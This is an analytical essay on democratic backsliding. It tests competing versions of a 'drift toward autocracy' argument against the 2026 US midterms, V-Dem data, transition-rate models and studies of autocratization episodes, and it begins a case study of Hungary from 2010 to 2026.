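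The president's party lost both chambers of Congress in the 2026 midterms. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) lists seven Senate seats that Democrats took from Republicans, in North Carolina, South Carolina, Ohio, Texas, Kansas, Iowa and Maine. Republicans had held the Senate 53 to 47, according to Outlook India's *US Midterm Election Results 2026* (2026). National Law Review's *2026 Midterm Election* (2026) gives Democrats at least 54 Senate seats, with Alaska and Mississippi undecided, and estimates that they will hold more than 250 of the 435 House seats. Trump said he would accept the results, according to International Business Times' *Democrats Flip House and Senate in 2026 Midterms* (2026).

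States had not yet certified these counts, but they are strong evidence that the governing party could lose a national election, which is what the minimal definition requires. The election could still have been tilted, because a large enough swing in votes can overcome a tilt. Florida's Republican legislature had redrawn districts to hurt Democrats, who won at least three of the redrawn seats anyway. A map like that can backfire, because a party with 55 percent support in each of ten districts wins all ten but loses them all if 6 percent of voters in each district switch to the other side.

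Trump was not on the ballot, so the midterms could not show whether a defeated president would leave office. Two tests that come sooner are whether every state certifies its results and whether all the winners take their seats in January 2027.

The 2026 election also offers a way to test the experts for bias. Before V-Dem publishes its next ratings, which will cover that election, an analyst could gather figures on how it was run, such as the numbers of rejected ballots, closed polling places and attacks on election workers. If these have hardly changed since 2022 but the experts lower the election score sharply, that would support the suspicion of bias. If they keep the score high despite their alarm about everything else, the suspicion would be weaker.

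### Which version each reading supports

V-Dem's scores for the United States fit version 3 of the drift argument best. The index fell from 0.85 to 0.73 during Trump's first term, rose to 0.79 by 2023, and then fell to 0.57 in two years. This resembles the case in which a second shock comes before a country has recovered from the first. The partial recovery counts against version 1, in which every deviation grows, although a defender of that version could call it a pause.

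Version 2's prediction for the United States depends on where the threshold is. If it is the line between liberal and electoral democracy, the country crossed it in 2025 and should keep becoming less democratic, so a sustained recovery would be evidence against that threshold. If the threshold is systematic fraud on election day, the country hasn't reached it.

By the minimal yes-or-no measure, the United States was a democracy before 2025 and still is, so there is no fall to explain. NPR reports that voters' main complaints in the midterms were the cost of living and perceived corruption. The unpopular government might have lost just as badly had it respected the courts and the press. Although the midterms look like a restoring force on this measure, a force that depends on prices will not reliably push back when democracy declines.

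Legislative constraints fell furthest of all the components, but they may also be the easiest to restore. They fell while the president's party controlled Congress and chose not to investigate him. From January, Democrats can hold hearings and block his nominees for the courts, though he keeps his veto. If the score for legislative constraints recovers, much of the fall in 2025 will have come from one party's temporary control of both branches, which doesn't lead to further decline unless that party can also make itself hard to remove. Replacing dismissed civil servants or restoring the confidence of frightened editors may take much longer.

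Likewise, the global trend that Little and Meng report does not support a worldwide drift, while V-Dem's population-weighted global average appears to. Neither figure is enough to judge version 3, which is about how often countries fall into autocracy and return to democracy, because an average can stay flat while many countries move in both directions.

### Signs of a wrong choice

A result that disappears when the index changes should be treated as a product of the index until someone explains the difference. The second index should use different evidence, since two sets of expert ratings may share the same error. Removing one large country at a time from a population-weighted figure also helps show how much the figure depends on each. In 2025, for example, the share of the world's people living in liberal democracies fell to 7 percent, the lowest in over 50 years. It would have been about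 11 percent if V-Dem had still classified the United States as a liberal democracy.

The share of countries that declined on at least one indicator can be high even when most indicators are unchanged, because a country with many indicators has many chances to decline on one. International IDEA reports that around 57 percent of countries declined on at least one key indicator between 2020 and 2025, but also that 81 percent of indicators across all countries did not change. If each country had 30 independent indicators, each with a 2.5 percent chance of a false decline, 53 percent of countries would show at least one decline through error alone. Errors would produce about as many advances as declines, however, so the balance between the two is more informative. Declines have outnumbered advances for 11 years in a row.

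A less obvious mistake is to use an index that includes the supposed cause. The drift argument holds that weaker courts and legislatures make governments harder to remove. The Liberal Democracy Index combines courts, legislatures and elections, so a fall in the index can't show that weaker courts or legislatures affected elections. To test the argument, an analyst should first measure how much courts and legislatures constrain governments, using expert ratings if necessary, and then check whether governments that removed those constraints became less likely to lose elections.

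## Estimating how often democracies fall and return

If governments that weaken courts and legislatures do become harder to remove, more democracies should eventually fall. An analyst who sorts countries into democracies and autocracies can count the falls and returns, then calculate what share of countries would be democracies in the long run if both rates continued. Version 3 of the drift argument depends on this calculation because that version holds only if falls are more likely than returns.

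### Two rates and a long-run share

Let a be the transition rate from democracy to autocracy and b the rate from autocracy to democracy. If D is the share of countries that are democracies, a share aD of all countries leaves democracy each year and a share b(1 − D) enters it. The two flows are equal when

D = b / (a + b).

If 1.5 percent of democracies fall each year and 2 percent of autocracies become democratic, then in the long run 57 percent of countries are democracies. At these rates, a democracy lasts 67 years on average (1/0.015). Half fall within 46 years, and the average is higher because a few last very long. A world that starts with a different share of democracies takes about 19 years to close half the gap to 57 percent.

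The share of countries that are democracies depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If both rates were half as high, democracies would last 133 years on average but still make up 57 percent of countries. So evidence that democracies last a long time doesn't show that most countries will be democracies.

*Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi 1997) classifies the regimes of 135 countries between about 1950 and 1990 as democracies or dictatorships, leaving out six countries that depended mainly on oil. Democracies fell 39 times in 1,611 country-years (one country observed for one year), so a was 2.42 percent. Dictatorships gave way to democracy 49 times in 2,380 country-years, so b was 2.06 percent. At these rates, 46 percent of countries would be democracies in the long run, and a democracy would last 41 years on average.

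These rates slightly favour autocracy, but chance could easily explain the difference. There are so few transitions that a rough 95 percent interval for the long-run share of democracies runs from 36 to 56 percent. The true uncertainty is larger, because this interval treats transitions as independent, when they often come in waves.

The rates also changed during those forty years. Przeworski and Limongi don't report separate rates for shorter periods, but among the 73 countries in their data that were already independent in 1950, they count 39 democracies in 1960, 31 in both 1968 and 1978, and 48 in 1990. If rates are constant, the share of democracies moves toward b/(a + b) and, apart from chance, doesn't pass it. The rates of 1960–68 therefore imply a long-run share of at most about 42 percent, and those of 1978–90 imply at least about 66 percent. An analyst applying the same method to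 the same countries would have forecast a mostly autocratic world in 1968 and a mostly democratic one in 1990.

Inferring the rates from the share of the world's countries that are democracies is also risky, because new countries enter the count. Between 1950 and 1960, the number of democracies among the older countries rose from 35 to 39. But only 3 of the 25 newly independent countries were democracies, so the overall share fell from 48 to 43 percent. This looks like drift toward autocracy, even though democracy became more common among the older countries.

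### How income changes the rates

A single pair of rates also doesn't show the large differences between rich and poor countries. The table combines some of Przeworski and Limongi's income groups and gives the long-run share that each pair of rates implies.

| Income per person (1985 dollars) | Democracies that fell per year | Dictatorships that became democratic per year | Long-run share of democracies |
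|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 12.5% | 0.7% | 5% |
| $1,001–2,000 | 5.7% | 2.5% | 30% |
| $2,001–4,000 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 39% |
| $4,001–7,000 | 1.2% | 5.6% | 83% |
| Over $7,000 | 0% | 3.3% | 100% |

Democracies lasted 41 years on average, but the average was 8 years in the poorest group and 85 in the $4,001–7,000 group, so the overall mean is a poor estimate for either group.

Using one pair of rates for all countries can give the right share of democracies but the wrong lifetimes. Suppose half the world's countries are poor, with a = 6 percent and b = 2 percent, and half are rich, with a = 0.2 percent and b = 5 percent. Once the shares have settled, about 61 percent of all countries are democracies, and the pooled rates give the same figure. But the pooled rates also give democracies a mean life of 72 years, although poor democracies last 17 years on average and rich ones 500.

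This study's evidence that democracies survive indefinitely above $6,055 is weaker than it sounds. The figure is Argentina's income in 1975, the highest at which any democracy in the data fell, so by definition no democracy in the data fell above it. The threshold also depends on one country, because without Argentina it would be $4,034, Uruguay's income in 1973.

Above the threshold, 32 democracies spent a combined 736 years without a fall. Even if each year were an independent test, a yearly risk of 0.4 percent would produce no falls over that period about one time in twenty. At that risk, a third of these democracies would fall within a century.

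Economic crises also threaten democracies, and their effect comes quickly. Democracies fell at a rate of 5.2 percent in the year after incomes shrank, compared with 1.6 percent after a year of growth. Democracies with incomes up to $2,000 had 107 years of shrinking incomes, and twelve democracies fell in the year after. Those with incomes above $6,055 had 252 such years, and none fell. This fits version 3's claim that shocks bring democracies down, but only for poorer countries.

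Dictatorships became more likely to give way to democracy as incomes rose to about $6,000, and less likely above that, though few were ever that rich. Przeworski and Limongi conclude that development sustains democracies but does little to create them. They warn against inferring too much from single cases such as Taiwan, which grew rich under dictatorship and held its first contested presidential election in the mid-1990s. Even without economic growth, a dictatorship with a constant 2 percent yearly risk of ending has about an even chance of disappearing between 1961 and 1995.

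Boix and Stokes later reopened the question of whether rich dictatorships are more likely to fall than poor ones. The answer has little effect on the long-run share of democracies among rich countries. Above $5,000, 0.23 percent of democracies and 5.7 percent of dictatorships fell each year, and these rates already imply a long-run share of 96 percent. If rich dictatorships fell more often (a higher b), the main effect would be to reach that level sooner.

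More recent cases cast doubt on the threshold. *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience* (Kaufman 2025) lists Hungary, Turkey and Venezuela as middle-income countries where democracy collapsed after observers had thought it secure. American consumer prices have roughly tripled since 1985, so $6,055 then is about $18,000 today, and Hungary's income per person is well above that. Whether Hungary is an exception depends on the measure. V-Dem classified it as an electoral autocracy, but by the minimal definition its democracy fell only if the government could no longer lose an election.

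### Age, coups and takeovers by incumbents

A democracy's age may matter as much as its income. *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation* (Svolik 2008) separates consolidated democracies, which no longer risk reverting to autocracy, from fragile ones, which do. Researchers can't directly observe which kind a democracy is, so they infer it from how long democracies survive and under what conditions. Suppose half of new democracies are consolidated from the start and each of the rest has a 5 percent chance of falling each year. A democracy that has lasted 20 years then has a 74 percent chance of being consolidated, and one that has lasted 50 years has a 93 percent chance.

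In *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2015), Svolik distinguishes coups from incumbent takeovers, in which an elected leader ends democracy from within. He finds that the risk of a coup falls as a democracy ages but the risk of an incumbent takeover doesn't. In a hypothetical democracy where the yearly risk of a coup starts at 3 percent and halves every ten years, while the risk of a takeover stays at 1 percent, the total falls from 4 percent to 1.2 percent after 40 years. The democracy would look consolidated, but most of the remaining risk would come from its own government, which is consistent with the drift argument.

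In *Is democracy in danger?*, Treisman (2021) classified how democracies broke down in several datasets. Incumbents were responsible for 49 percent of the breakdowns in the Polity data, which go back to the early nineteenth century, and for 76 percent in Freedom House's data since 1972. Incumbent takeovers are now more frequent than coups, but Treisman attributes this to a sharp fall in coups, not to an unusual number of takeovers.

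His statistical models also contradict Svolik's result. In both the Polity and Freedom House data, countries with a longer history of democracy have a lower risk of takeover by the incumbent. A third dataset shows the same pattern, but it could be due to chance. Whether age protects a democracy from its own government is therefore unsettled, which weakens any argument that a country is safe because its democracy is old.

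### Whether rich, old democracies are safe

Brownlee and Miao argue in *Why Democracies Survive* (2022) that rich, long-established democracies rarely die. They acknowledge troubling parallels with the interwar years, but warn that Fascist Italy and Nazi Germany are famous because they were exceptional. Treisman reaches a similar conclusion in *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023), the published version of his paper. He attributes almost all of the recent deterioration to the lower incomes and newer institutions of countries that democratized in the wave that began in the 1970s.

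Treisman's models estimate how a democracy's yearly risk of breakdown varies with its income, growth, age and other conditions. In the main Polity model of the 2021 draft, doubling a country's income cuts the risk by about a third, and an extra percentage point of growth cuts it by 8 percent. Income inequality has no clear effect. When he adds measures of state capacity, inequality and oil income, income no longer has a clear effect, but state capacity tracks income so closely that the model can hardly separate their effects.

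In an earlier analysis published by Good Authority, he estimated that the yearly risk of democratic breakdown in the United States was as high as almost 1 in 25 in the nineteenth century and had fallen below 1 in 3,000 by 2016. Using the same model, he estimated that the risk was 78 times higher in Weimar Germany in 1932 than in the United States in 2016, and 203 times higher in Chile in 1972.

Those multiples imply a yearly risk of at most 2.6 percent for Germany and 6.8 percent for Chile. Both democracies collapsed the following year, so such a model can assign a fairly low risk to a country close to collapse. A yearly risk of 1 in 3,000 implies that a democracy would last 3,000 years on average, far longer than any record that could confirm it. The number comes from extending a fitted curve to the United States, which is unusually rich and has an unusually old democracy. The model gives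 better evidence that the United States was safer than most democracies than that its risk was near 1 in 3,000. Treisman warns that the pattern could change.

Critics think it already has. Mounk (2022), in *The Danger is Real*, accuses Brownlee and Miao of reviving a dead consensus without seriously examining current trends. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026) argues that older, historically grounded theories would have led us to expect backsliding in the West, particularly in the United States. Kaufman accepts that outright collapses are few but objects that counting only these leaves out serious declines that stop short of autocracy. He lists 24 democracies that have backslid and counts 12 that became electoral autocracies.

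The objection is easier to assess if we split a into two parts, the chance that a serious decline begins in a given year and the chance that it ends in autocracy. Suppose a rich democracy has a 0.2 percent chance of starting a decline each year, and half of those declines end in autocracy. Then a is 0.1 percent and the mean life is 1,000 years. If declines become ten times as common, the mean life drops to 100 years, even if still only half of them end in autocracy. Falls among rich democracies are so rare that it could take decades for the change to show up in the count of falls.

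Much of the backsliding on Kaufman's list happened in poorer countries, so the list doesn't show that half of declines in rich countries end in autocracy. South Korea and the United States both remained democracies by his count, but their presence on the list shows that wealth doesn't prevent a decline from starting. Stanford's *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, summarizing Treisman, similarly says that the quality of American democracy can erode even when the odds of breakdown are very low.

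### Twenty-one levels instead of two

Klimm extends the two-rate calculation to the 21 levels of the Polity score by estimating the yearly probabilities of moving between them. Some moves never happened, so he adds a small amount to every count to give each move some chance of happening. He then calculates the distribution of countries across scores at which moves up and down balance.

In that distribution, 46 percent of countries are full democracies, 26 percent are partial democracies and 28 percent are autocracies. Before falling to that level, the share of autocracies rises to 34 percent in 2063, because partial democracies are more likely to become autocracies than full democracies in the short run. A model can therefore predict more than four decades of growing autocracy even if full democracies eventually outnumber autocracies, so those decades alone would not confirm the claim that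 democracies drift toward autocracy.

Klimm's mean life for a full democracy is 337 years, eight times the figure from Przeworski and Limongi, but the two numbers measure different things. Klimm counts the years from when a country has the top score of +10 until its score falls below zero. Przeworski and Limongi include every democracy, however new or fragile, over four decades when many poor democracies fell.

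Some large changes to the data hardly affect his result. Removing the post-Soviet states raises the share of full democracies from 46 to 47 percent. Assuming, contrary to fact, that twelve countries at the centre of the Arab Spring became full democracies in 2011 raises it to 51 percent. But the results vary widely by region, with the most autocracies in Asia and Africa. A single table of probabilities for the whole world therefore has the same weakness as a single pair of rates.

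The method also assumes that a country's next score depends only on its present score, not on how long it has had that score or what came before. Klimm tested this by comparing models that use different numbers of past scores, and the model that uses only the present score did best. But a model that also uses the previous year's score has 8,820 free probabilities to estimate instead of 420, from about 17,000 country-years of data. The test penalizes extra parameters, so the result may mean only that there is too little data for a model of this kind that includes earlier scores.

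### When an average life may not exist

Two studies by physicists and political scientists look at how countries move instead of when they cross a line. The first, *Unraveling 20th-century political regime dynamics using the physics of diffusion*, later appeared as *Scaling laws of political regime dynamics* (Pirker-Diaz, Wilson and colleagues, 2025). It uses 25 V-Dem variables on elections and related freedoms for 1900 to 2021, which give 12,296 country-years. The researchers group country-years with similar ratings and measure how far the countries in each group have moved one, two and three years later. They describe the average squared distance after t years as

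K × t^α.

K measures the size of the movement, and α measures how it builds up over time. If countries wander at random, α is 1 and the squared distance triples between the first year and the third. If α is 0.5, the squared distance grows by a factor of only 1.7.

Full democracies such as postwar Norway have a low K and an α below 1, which means they change little and gradually. Electoral autocracies such as communist Albania also have an α below 1, but their K is high because they stay the same for decades and then change drastically. Many countries in between move almost at random. Poland shifted from the slower pattern to a random one between 2015 and 2019.

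This is further evidence against using a single rate for all countries. But the method measures distance, not direction, so it can't show whether falls outnumber returns. Three years is also a short time for judging long-run stability.

In the second study, Uhlig and colleagues use a map of regimes from *The principal components of electoral regimes* (Wiesner, Bien and Wilson, 2024). One axis measures how democratic a country is overall, and the other measures the balance between well-run elections and civil liberties. Uhlig and colleagues then measure how far each country moves on the map each year and how much time passes between noticeable changes.

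They find that the waits have a heavy tail, meaning that very long ones are much more common than they would be if the yearly risk were constant. The chance that a wait lasts longer than t years is roughly 1/t, so about 10 percent of waits exceed 10 years and 1 percent exceed 100. With a constant 10 percent chance of change each year, only about 1 wait in 38,000 would exceed 100 years.

A distribution with this tail has no finite average. If an analyst cuts off every wait at the length of the record, the average is 4.4 years for a 30-year record, 5.8 for 120 years and 7.9 for 1,000 years. It keeps growing with the length of the record because rare, extremely long waits keep adding to it. The chance that a country changes in the next year also falls the longer it has waited, from about 9 percent after 10 years without change to about 2 percent after 50.

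Most of these waits end in a small change, so they aren't the lifetimes of democracies. But a democracy lasts at least as long as its first wait, so if the waits of democracies have no finite average, their lifetimes have none either. In that case, 1/a reflects the length of the record as much as the durability of democracy. The formula b/(a + b) also becomes unreliable, because the share of time that one country spends as a democracy may not approach the average across countries.

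The average wait may not be infinite. It depends on an exponent that Uhlig and colleagues estimate at about 1. If the true value were 1.1, the average wait would be 11 years, and a record of little more than a century is too short to reliably distinguish 1.1 from 1. A mixture of countries with different constant risks could also produce a heavy tail. And some waits may reflect the election calendar, which determines when V-Dem updates its election ratings. Uhlig and colleagues' simulation closely reproduces how much 108 countries moved from 1990 to 2020, but 31 years is too short to test waits of a century.

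Estimating the chance of surviving a fixed period avoids the problem, because that chance exists whether or not the average does. In Przeworski and Limongi's data, a democracy with an income of $4,001 to $7,000 had about a 70 percent chance of lasting another 30 years if it stayed in that income range. Democracies above $6,055 went a combined 736 years without a fall, which suggests that their chance of lasting 30 years was at least about 89 percent. Both figures assume that the conditions of 1950 to 1990 still hold.

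## Following what happens after a decline begins

Premise 2 of the drift argument is that a first loss of democracy makes another more likely. Yearly rates don't show whether this is true, because they measure only how often democracies fall. To test it, researchers follow democracies from the start of a decline and compare how many recover with how many keep falling.

### How a decline becomes an episode

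Most of this research uses the Episodes of Regime Transformation dataset, which Maerz, Edgell and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Episodes of regime transformation*. The dataset draws on V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1. An autocratization episode begins when the score falls by at least 0.01 in a year, but the dataset includes it only if the total fall reaches 0.10. The episode ends when the score rises by 0.03 in one year or by 0.10 over five years, or when five years pass without another fall.

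Suppose a democracy's score falls from 0.80 to 0.78, then to 0.75 and 0.72. If it regains 0.03 the next year, the dataset does not record the decline. If it falls to 0.69 before recovering, the total loss is 0.11, and the dataset records an episode that began with the fall to 0.78.

Under these rules, a democracy breaks down if the country stops holding multiparty elections. It also breaks down if V-Dem reclassifies the country as an electoral autocracy and the country then either holds an unfair election or stays in that category for five years. Turkey's episode began in 2007 and led to breakdown in 2014, so a yes-or-no classification would miss the first seven years of decline.

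The rules apply no matter who caused the fall, so they cover coups as well as backsliding. Researchers interested only in backsliding have to select cases. For example, *Democracy in Trouble*, by Williamson, Akor and Edgell, covers only episodes in which growing executive power contributed to the decline.

### How many declines end in breakdown

Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021), in *How democracies prevail*, separate a democracy's chance of avoiding an episode of decline from its chance of surviving one. Between 1900 and 2019, 96 episodes began in democracies across 64 countries. A democracy that was not already in decline had about a 98 percent chance of avoiding an episode in a given year. At that rate, its chance of avoiding one for thirty years is about 51 percent. Similarly, Nord and Lindberg (2025) report in a V-Dem policy brief on U-turns that 54 percent of democracies have avoided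 backsliding since 1994.

Of the 96 episodes, 59 began after 1992. The rate rose about fivefold, from 0.4 a year to more than two, but there were also many more democracies after 1992. The two periods contain about the same number of democratic country-years, so the risk to each democracy in a given year rose by roughly 60 percent.

By the end of 2019, 84 of the episodes had a known outcome. Democracy broke down in 65 and survived in 19, or 23 percent. Maerz and colleagues add that after 51 of the 65 breakdowns, the country kept becoming less democratic. All 19 surviving democracies regained some of what they had lost, and none settled at a lower level of democracy.

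Boese and colleagues find that democracies with strong courts and a longer history of democracy are more likely both to avoid an episode of decline and to survive one. Economic development is associated with avoiding an episode but not with surviving one. Wealth may therefore protect democracies mainly by preventing serious declines, and may not help once one has begun. Few rich democracies have entered such a decline, though, so an effect of wealth on survival would be hard to detect.

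### What becomes of 100 declines

Boese and colleagues end their analysis at democratic breakdown, while Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) also study what happens afterward in *When Autocratization is Reversed*. They count an episode of decline as a U-turn if a substantial recovery follows within five years of its end and is linked to the decline, for example because the opposition mobilized against it. Ghana's democratization in 1992 doesn't qualify, because the 1981 coup had created a regime that lasted a decade.

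The version published in 2025 counts 102 U-turns between 1900 and 2023, or 52 percent of all autocratization episodes. Over the last thirty years, the share is 73 percent. About 90 percent of U-turns restored the earlier level of democracy or improved on it.

We can learn little about democracies from these percentages, because an autocracy that becomes harsher and then returns to its earlier level also counts as a U-turn. In the 2024 version, which has data to 2022, only 44 of 98 U-turns began in democracies, and in 39 of those 44, democracy broke down before it recovered. The studies also use different lists of episodes. The 52 percent is a share of 198 episodes, according to slides by Nord, while Maerz and colleagues count 253 episodes up to 2019.

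Nord and Lindberg give separate figures for the 99 episodes that began in democracies up to 2023, 15 of which were still undecided. The table shows outcomes per 100 decided episodes, calculated from their counts and those of Boese and colleagues.

| Outcome | 1900–2019, Boese and colleagues | 1900–2023, Nord and Lindberg | 1994–2023, Nord and Lindberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy survived | 23 | 11 | 16 |
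| Democracy broke down | 77 | 89 | 84 |
| Broke down, then recovered in a U-turn | Not studied | 46 | 45 |
| Broke down without a U-turn | Not studied | 43 | 39 |

So democracy survived or soon returned in about 60 of every 100 declines. The 46 in the middle column is based on the assumption that Nord and Lindberg's 46 percent refers to decided episodes. That gives 39 cases, as many as Nord and colleagues counted up to 2022. For the period since 1994, Nord and Lindberg report that U-turns followed 54 percent of breakdowns, which gives the 45 in the last column. They also put these recoveries at 42 percent of all episodes in democracies, so they must have used a slightly different base for one of the two figures.

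The studies disagree more seriously about survival. Boese and colleagues count 19 survivals. Nord and Lindberg count only 9, although their data run four years longer. Most of the gap comes from old cases, since Boese and colleagues count about eight survivals before 1993 and Nord and Lindberg count one before 1994. Revised scores or a changed definition of survival could explain this. Nord and Lindberg also repeat the earlier estimate that roughly 80 percent of episodes end in breakdown, which doesn't fit their own survival figure of 11 percent. The safest reading is that between a tenth and a quarter of democracies survive an episode.

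Between 13 and 36 percent of the episodes since 1994 will have ended in survival, depending on how many of the 15 undecided countries avoid breakdown. Survival can be temporary. In January 2025, Nord and Lindberg named the United States, Brazil and Poland as recent examples of democracies that had avoided breakdown. The United States' V-Dem score fell more that year than in any other year on record.

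Successful reversals came about five years after the decline began, on average. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy has broken down and then regained its earlier level after a decline lasting more than ten years. Nord and Lindberg conclude that reversal becomes close to impossible after that. But the same pattern could appear if some declines were harder to reverse from the start. Suppose half of all declines have a 30 percent chance of reversing each year and the other half have a 2 percent chance. After ten years, about 97 percent of the remaining declines would be ones with the lower chance, even though no decline had become harder to reverse. Acting early may still be good advice, but this pattern alone doesn't show that declines compound or that delay makes recovery harder.

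### Whether the recoveries last

*The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) examines countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back. Nearly 90 percent of those that returned after 1994 failed to keep the recovered level of democracy for five years. Among those that returned before 1994, 81.8 percent kept it that long.

The sample comes from V-Dem's data on turnarounds up to 2022 and contains 19 recoveries before 1994 and 21 after. A recovery counts as failed if the Electoral Democracy Index drops by more than 0.05 within five years. Of the 21 later recoveries, only those in Mali and Malawi avoided such a drop, and both countries became non-democratic in the sixth year.

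The percentages don't quite match the counts. The reported success rate of 10.5 percent is 2 out of 19, not 2 out of 21, and no whole number of cases is 81.8 percent of 19. Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge that five of the 21 recoveries ended in 2022, the last year of the data, so it was too early to judge them. Without those five, 14 of 16 failed, or 88 percent, so the headline figure still holds. With so few cases, the true success rate could plausibly be between 2 and 38 percent, but even 38 percent is far below the earlier rate.

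Other features of the test make failure look more common. A recovery that ended between 2018 and 2021 could already have failed by 2022 but could not yet have lasted five years. A loss of 0.05 is also only half of what the episodes dataset requires for a decline, so a country can fail the test while remaining a democracy. In that dataset, a fall of 0.03 in one year is enough to end a recovery. If the turnaround data use the same rule, some recoveries had already lost more than half of the permitted 0.05 when the five years began. But these thresholds would apply equally to the recoveries before 1994, so they can't explain why the later ones were so much less durable.

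Bianchi and colleagues give three reasons for the failures. The first, which resembles compounding, is that officials and laws from the autocratic period remain in place and obstruct the next government. In Sri Lanka, Maithripala Sirisena won the presidency in 2015 on a promise to limit its powers, but loyalists of his predecessor, Mahinda Rajapaksa, still filled many institutions. In 2018 Sirisena dismissed the prime minister and tried to install Rajapaksa. His attempt also illustrates the second reason, that new leaders are tempted to keep the powers they inherit. The third is that foreign governments now do less to support democracy.

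They also use Brazil and Poland as examples of fragile recovery. Nord and Lindberg list both as having avoided breakdown, so neither belongs among countries that became autocracies and then returned to democracy. V-Dem (2026) reports that both were still becoming more democratic in 2025.

V-Dem's researchers don't appear to have published a direct reply, but some of them had reached a compatible conclusion a year earlier. In *State of the world 2023*, Angiolillo, Lundstedt and colleagues (2024) found that U-turns made up 46 percent of democratization episodes in the early 2020s, up from 18 percent in the 2000s. About 45 percent of autocratization episodes were reversals of a recent democratization. They interpret this as a sign of growing volatility, the word Bianchi and colleagues also use. A country that repeatedly moves back and forth between democracy and autocracy is unstable without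 drifting toward autocracy.

### The declines that never became episodes

All these studies include only declines of at least 0.10, so they leave out every decline that reversed before reaching that size. This makes declines look self-reinforcing even when they aren't.

Suppose a democracy's score is equally likely to rise or fall by 0.01 each year, and democracy breaks down if the score falls 0.20 below its starting level. The chance of breaking down before returning to the starting level is the loss so far divided by 0.20. It is 5 percent for a country that has lost 0.01, 25 percent for one that has lost 0.05, and 50 percent for one that has lost 0.10. An analyst who looks only at declines that reach 0.10 will find that half end in breakdown, even though the score was as likely to rise as to fall every year.

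The observed breakdown rate of 77 percent is higher than that, but many democracies start closer to the line, which Bianchi and colleagues put at 0.5. A democracy that starts at 0.62 and loses 0.10 is only 0.02 above the line, and coin tosses alone would take it there five times out of six. A democracy that starts at 0.58 can't enter the dataset without crossing the line. Boese and colleagues found that democracies entered episodes from widely varying levels, so an analyst can't tell from one overall breakdown rate whether declines compounded. The analyst would need to compare breakdown rates among countries that started at similar levels.

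A democracy's final breakdown may also have a different cause from its initial decline. Maerz and colleagues report that more than a third of the episodes that ended in breakdown included a coup, usually late in the episode. They found no successful coups in episodes that democracies survived. Where a coup occurred, soldiers may have ended a democracy that an elected government had only weakened. A weakened democracy may be easier to overthrow. That would be a kind of compounding, but it wouldn't strengthen the government's own hold on power.

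### Following every decline forward

A fair test would choose its cases without looking at what happened next. It would take every first fall in a country's democracy score that is too large to be measurement error, follow each country for a fixed number of years, and compare these countries with others that had the same score but had not just fallen. If losses compound, the countries that had just fallen should lose more than the others over that period.

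*Eroding Regimes* (Coppedge 2017) comes closest to this. Coppedge selected 3,089 country-years in which a country had been at least minimally democratic for eight years, still held elections and was not under foreign occupation, and measured how much its score on the Liberal Democracy Index had changed five years later. In about 2,000 cases there was no net decline. About 95 percent of the declines were small, with the score falling by less than 0.09 in 941 cases and by more in only 54, from 23 countries.

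The five-year periods behind these figures overlap, so one long decline can count several times. Coppedge also excluded countries once they stopped holding elections, which removes some of the worst outcomes. He chose 0.09 because it is about three times the index's standard error, so many of the small falls may be errors in the ratings. But even if four in five of the small falls were errors, 78 percent of the real declines would have stayed small.

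Coppedge separates two kinds of decline. In one, governments increasingly repress speech, the media and civil liberties. In the other, the executive gains power at the expense of courts and the legislature. Both slightly increase the risk that elections will be suspended, though repression increases it more. This is fairly direct evidence that decline compounds. A stronger result is that weakening courts and legislatures tends to increase corruption.

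His figures also provide a benchmark for the failed recoveries. Only about a third of the established democracies lost any ground over five years, while 14 of 16 recovered democracies lost more than 0.05. The two studies use different indices and somewhat different tests, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Democracies that have recently broken down and returned are more likely to decline again. Either the breakdown did lasting damage, or these countries were fragile from the start. Researchers would need to compare them with equally new democracies that had no recent breakdown to tell which.

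Uhlig and colleagues avoid the selection problem in another way, by using every yearly movement on their map of regimes, however small. For most countries, the average squared distance travelled grows roughly in proportion to time, as it would if countries moved at random. It would grow faster if a movement usually led to more in the same direction. But this calculation combines rises with falls and democracies with autocracies, so it could miss a pattern in which declines lead to further declines only in democracies.

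### Which version fits

Version 1, in which every deviation grows, fits worst, because most declines in established democracies stay small. The outcomes of the 84 completed episodes give version 2 some support. In each episode, democracy either broke down or regained ground, as the threshold equation predicts. But about half of the countries where it broke down recovered soon afterwards, so a country that crosses the line between democracy and autocracy can't be expected to keep declining. If there is a threshold, it is lower than that line or differs between countries.

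Version 3, in which shocks push democracies too far, fits best. The large declines Coppedge lists in Argentina, Germany, Austria, Estonia and Latvia, and the first of two in Uruguay, all came between 1930 and 1934, during the Great Depression. The coups late in many episodes also look more like shocks than like further steps by the government. But version 3 also requires returns to democracy to be rarer than falls, and the studies of U-turns count only quick returns. Since 1994, 39% of declines have led to an autocracy without a quick return, and whether version 3 is right depends on how long those autocracies last.

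## Testing the argument on Hungary, 2010 to 2026

Until April 2026, Hungary was a standard example of an elected government that had made itself very hard to remove. Haggard and Kaufman, in *The Anatomy of Backsliding*, judged that the country had "probably crossed the line into authoritarianism". They describe backsliding as a series of small bites, "each one providing the basis for the next", which is close to premise 2 of the drift argument. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán and his party, Fidesz, took such steps for 16 years, then lost to Tisza, a party that had never run for parliament.

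### Sixteen years of advantages

In 2010 Fidesz and its ally, the Christian Democrats, won 52.7 percent of the vote and 68 percent of the seats. The electoral law dated from 1989, so they had not won by changing the rules in their own favor. Their seats gave them the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution. A rule from 1995 required four fifths of parliament to agree on how to draft a new constitution, but Fidesz deleted that rule, which took only a two-thirds vote.

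Parliament adopted the new constitution in 2011 without opposition votes. This added little to the electoral tilt directly, but it made later steps harder to undo, because many basic rules were now in "cardinal laws" that only a two-thirds majority can change. Hispán (2026), in *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary*, a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, notes that such rules should normally encourage consensus. In Hungary they let one party limit what its successors could change. For example, a new government with 55 percent of the seats could not have changed the electoral system.

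Fidesz also enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 to 15 judges and chose the new ones. It lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges to 62, which forced out senior ones, and removed the chief justice, András Baka, three years before his term ended. These changes had no immediate effect on elections, but they later protected the party's other advantages. Hispán reports that in several cases about public broadcasters and equal opportunity, the Constitutional Court annulled rulings in which the Supreme Court had found violations.

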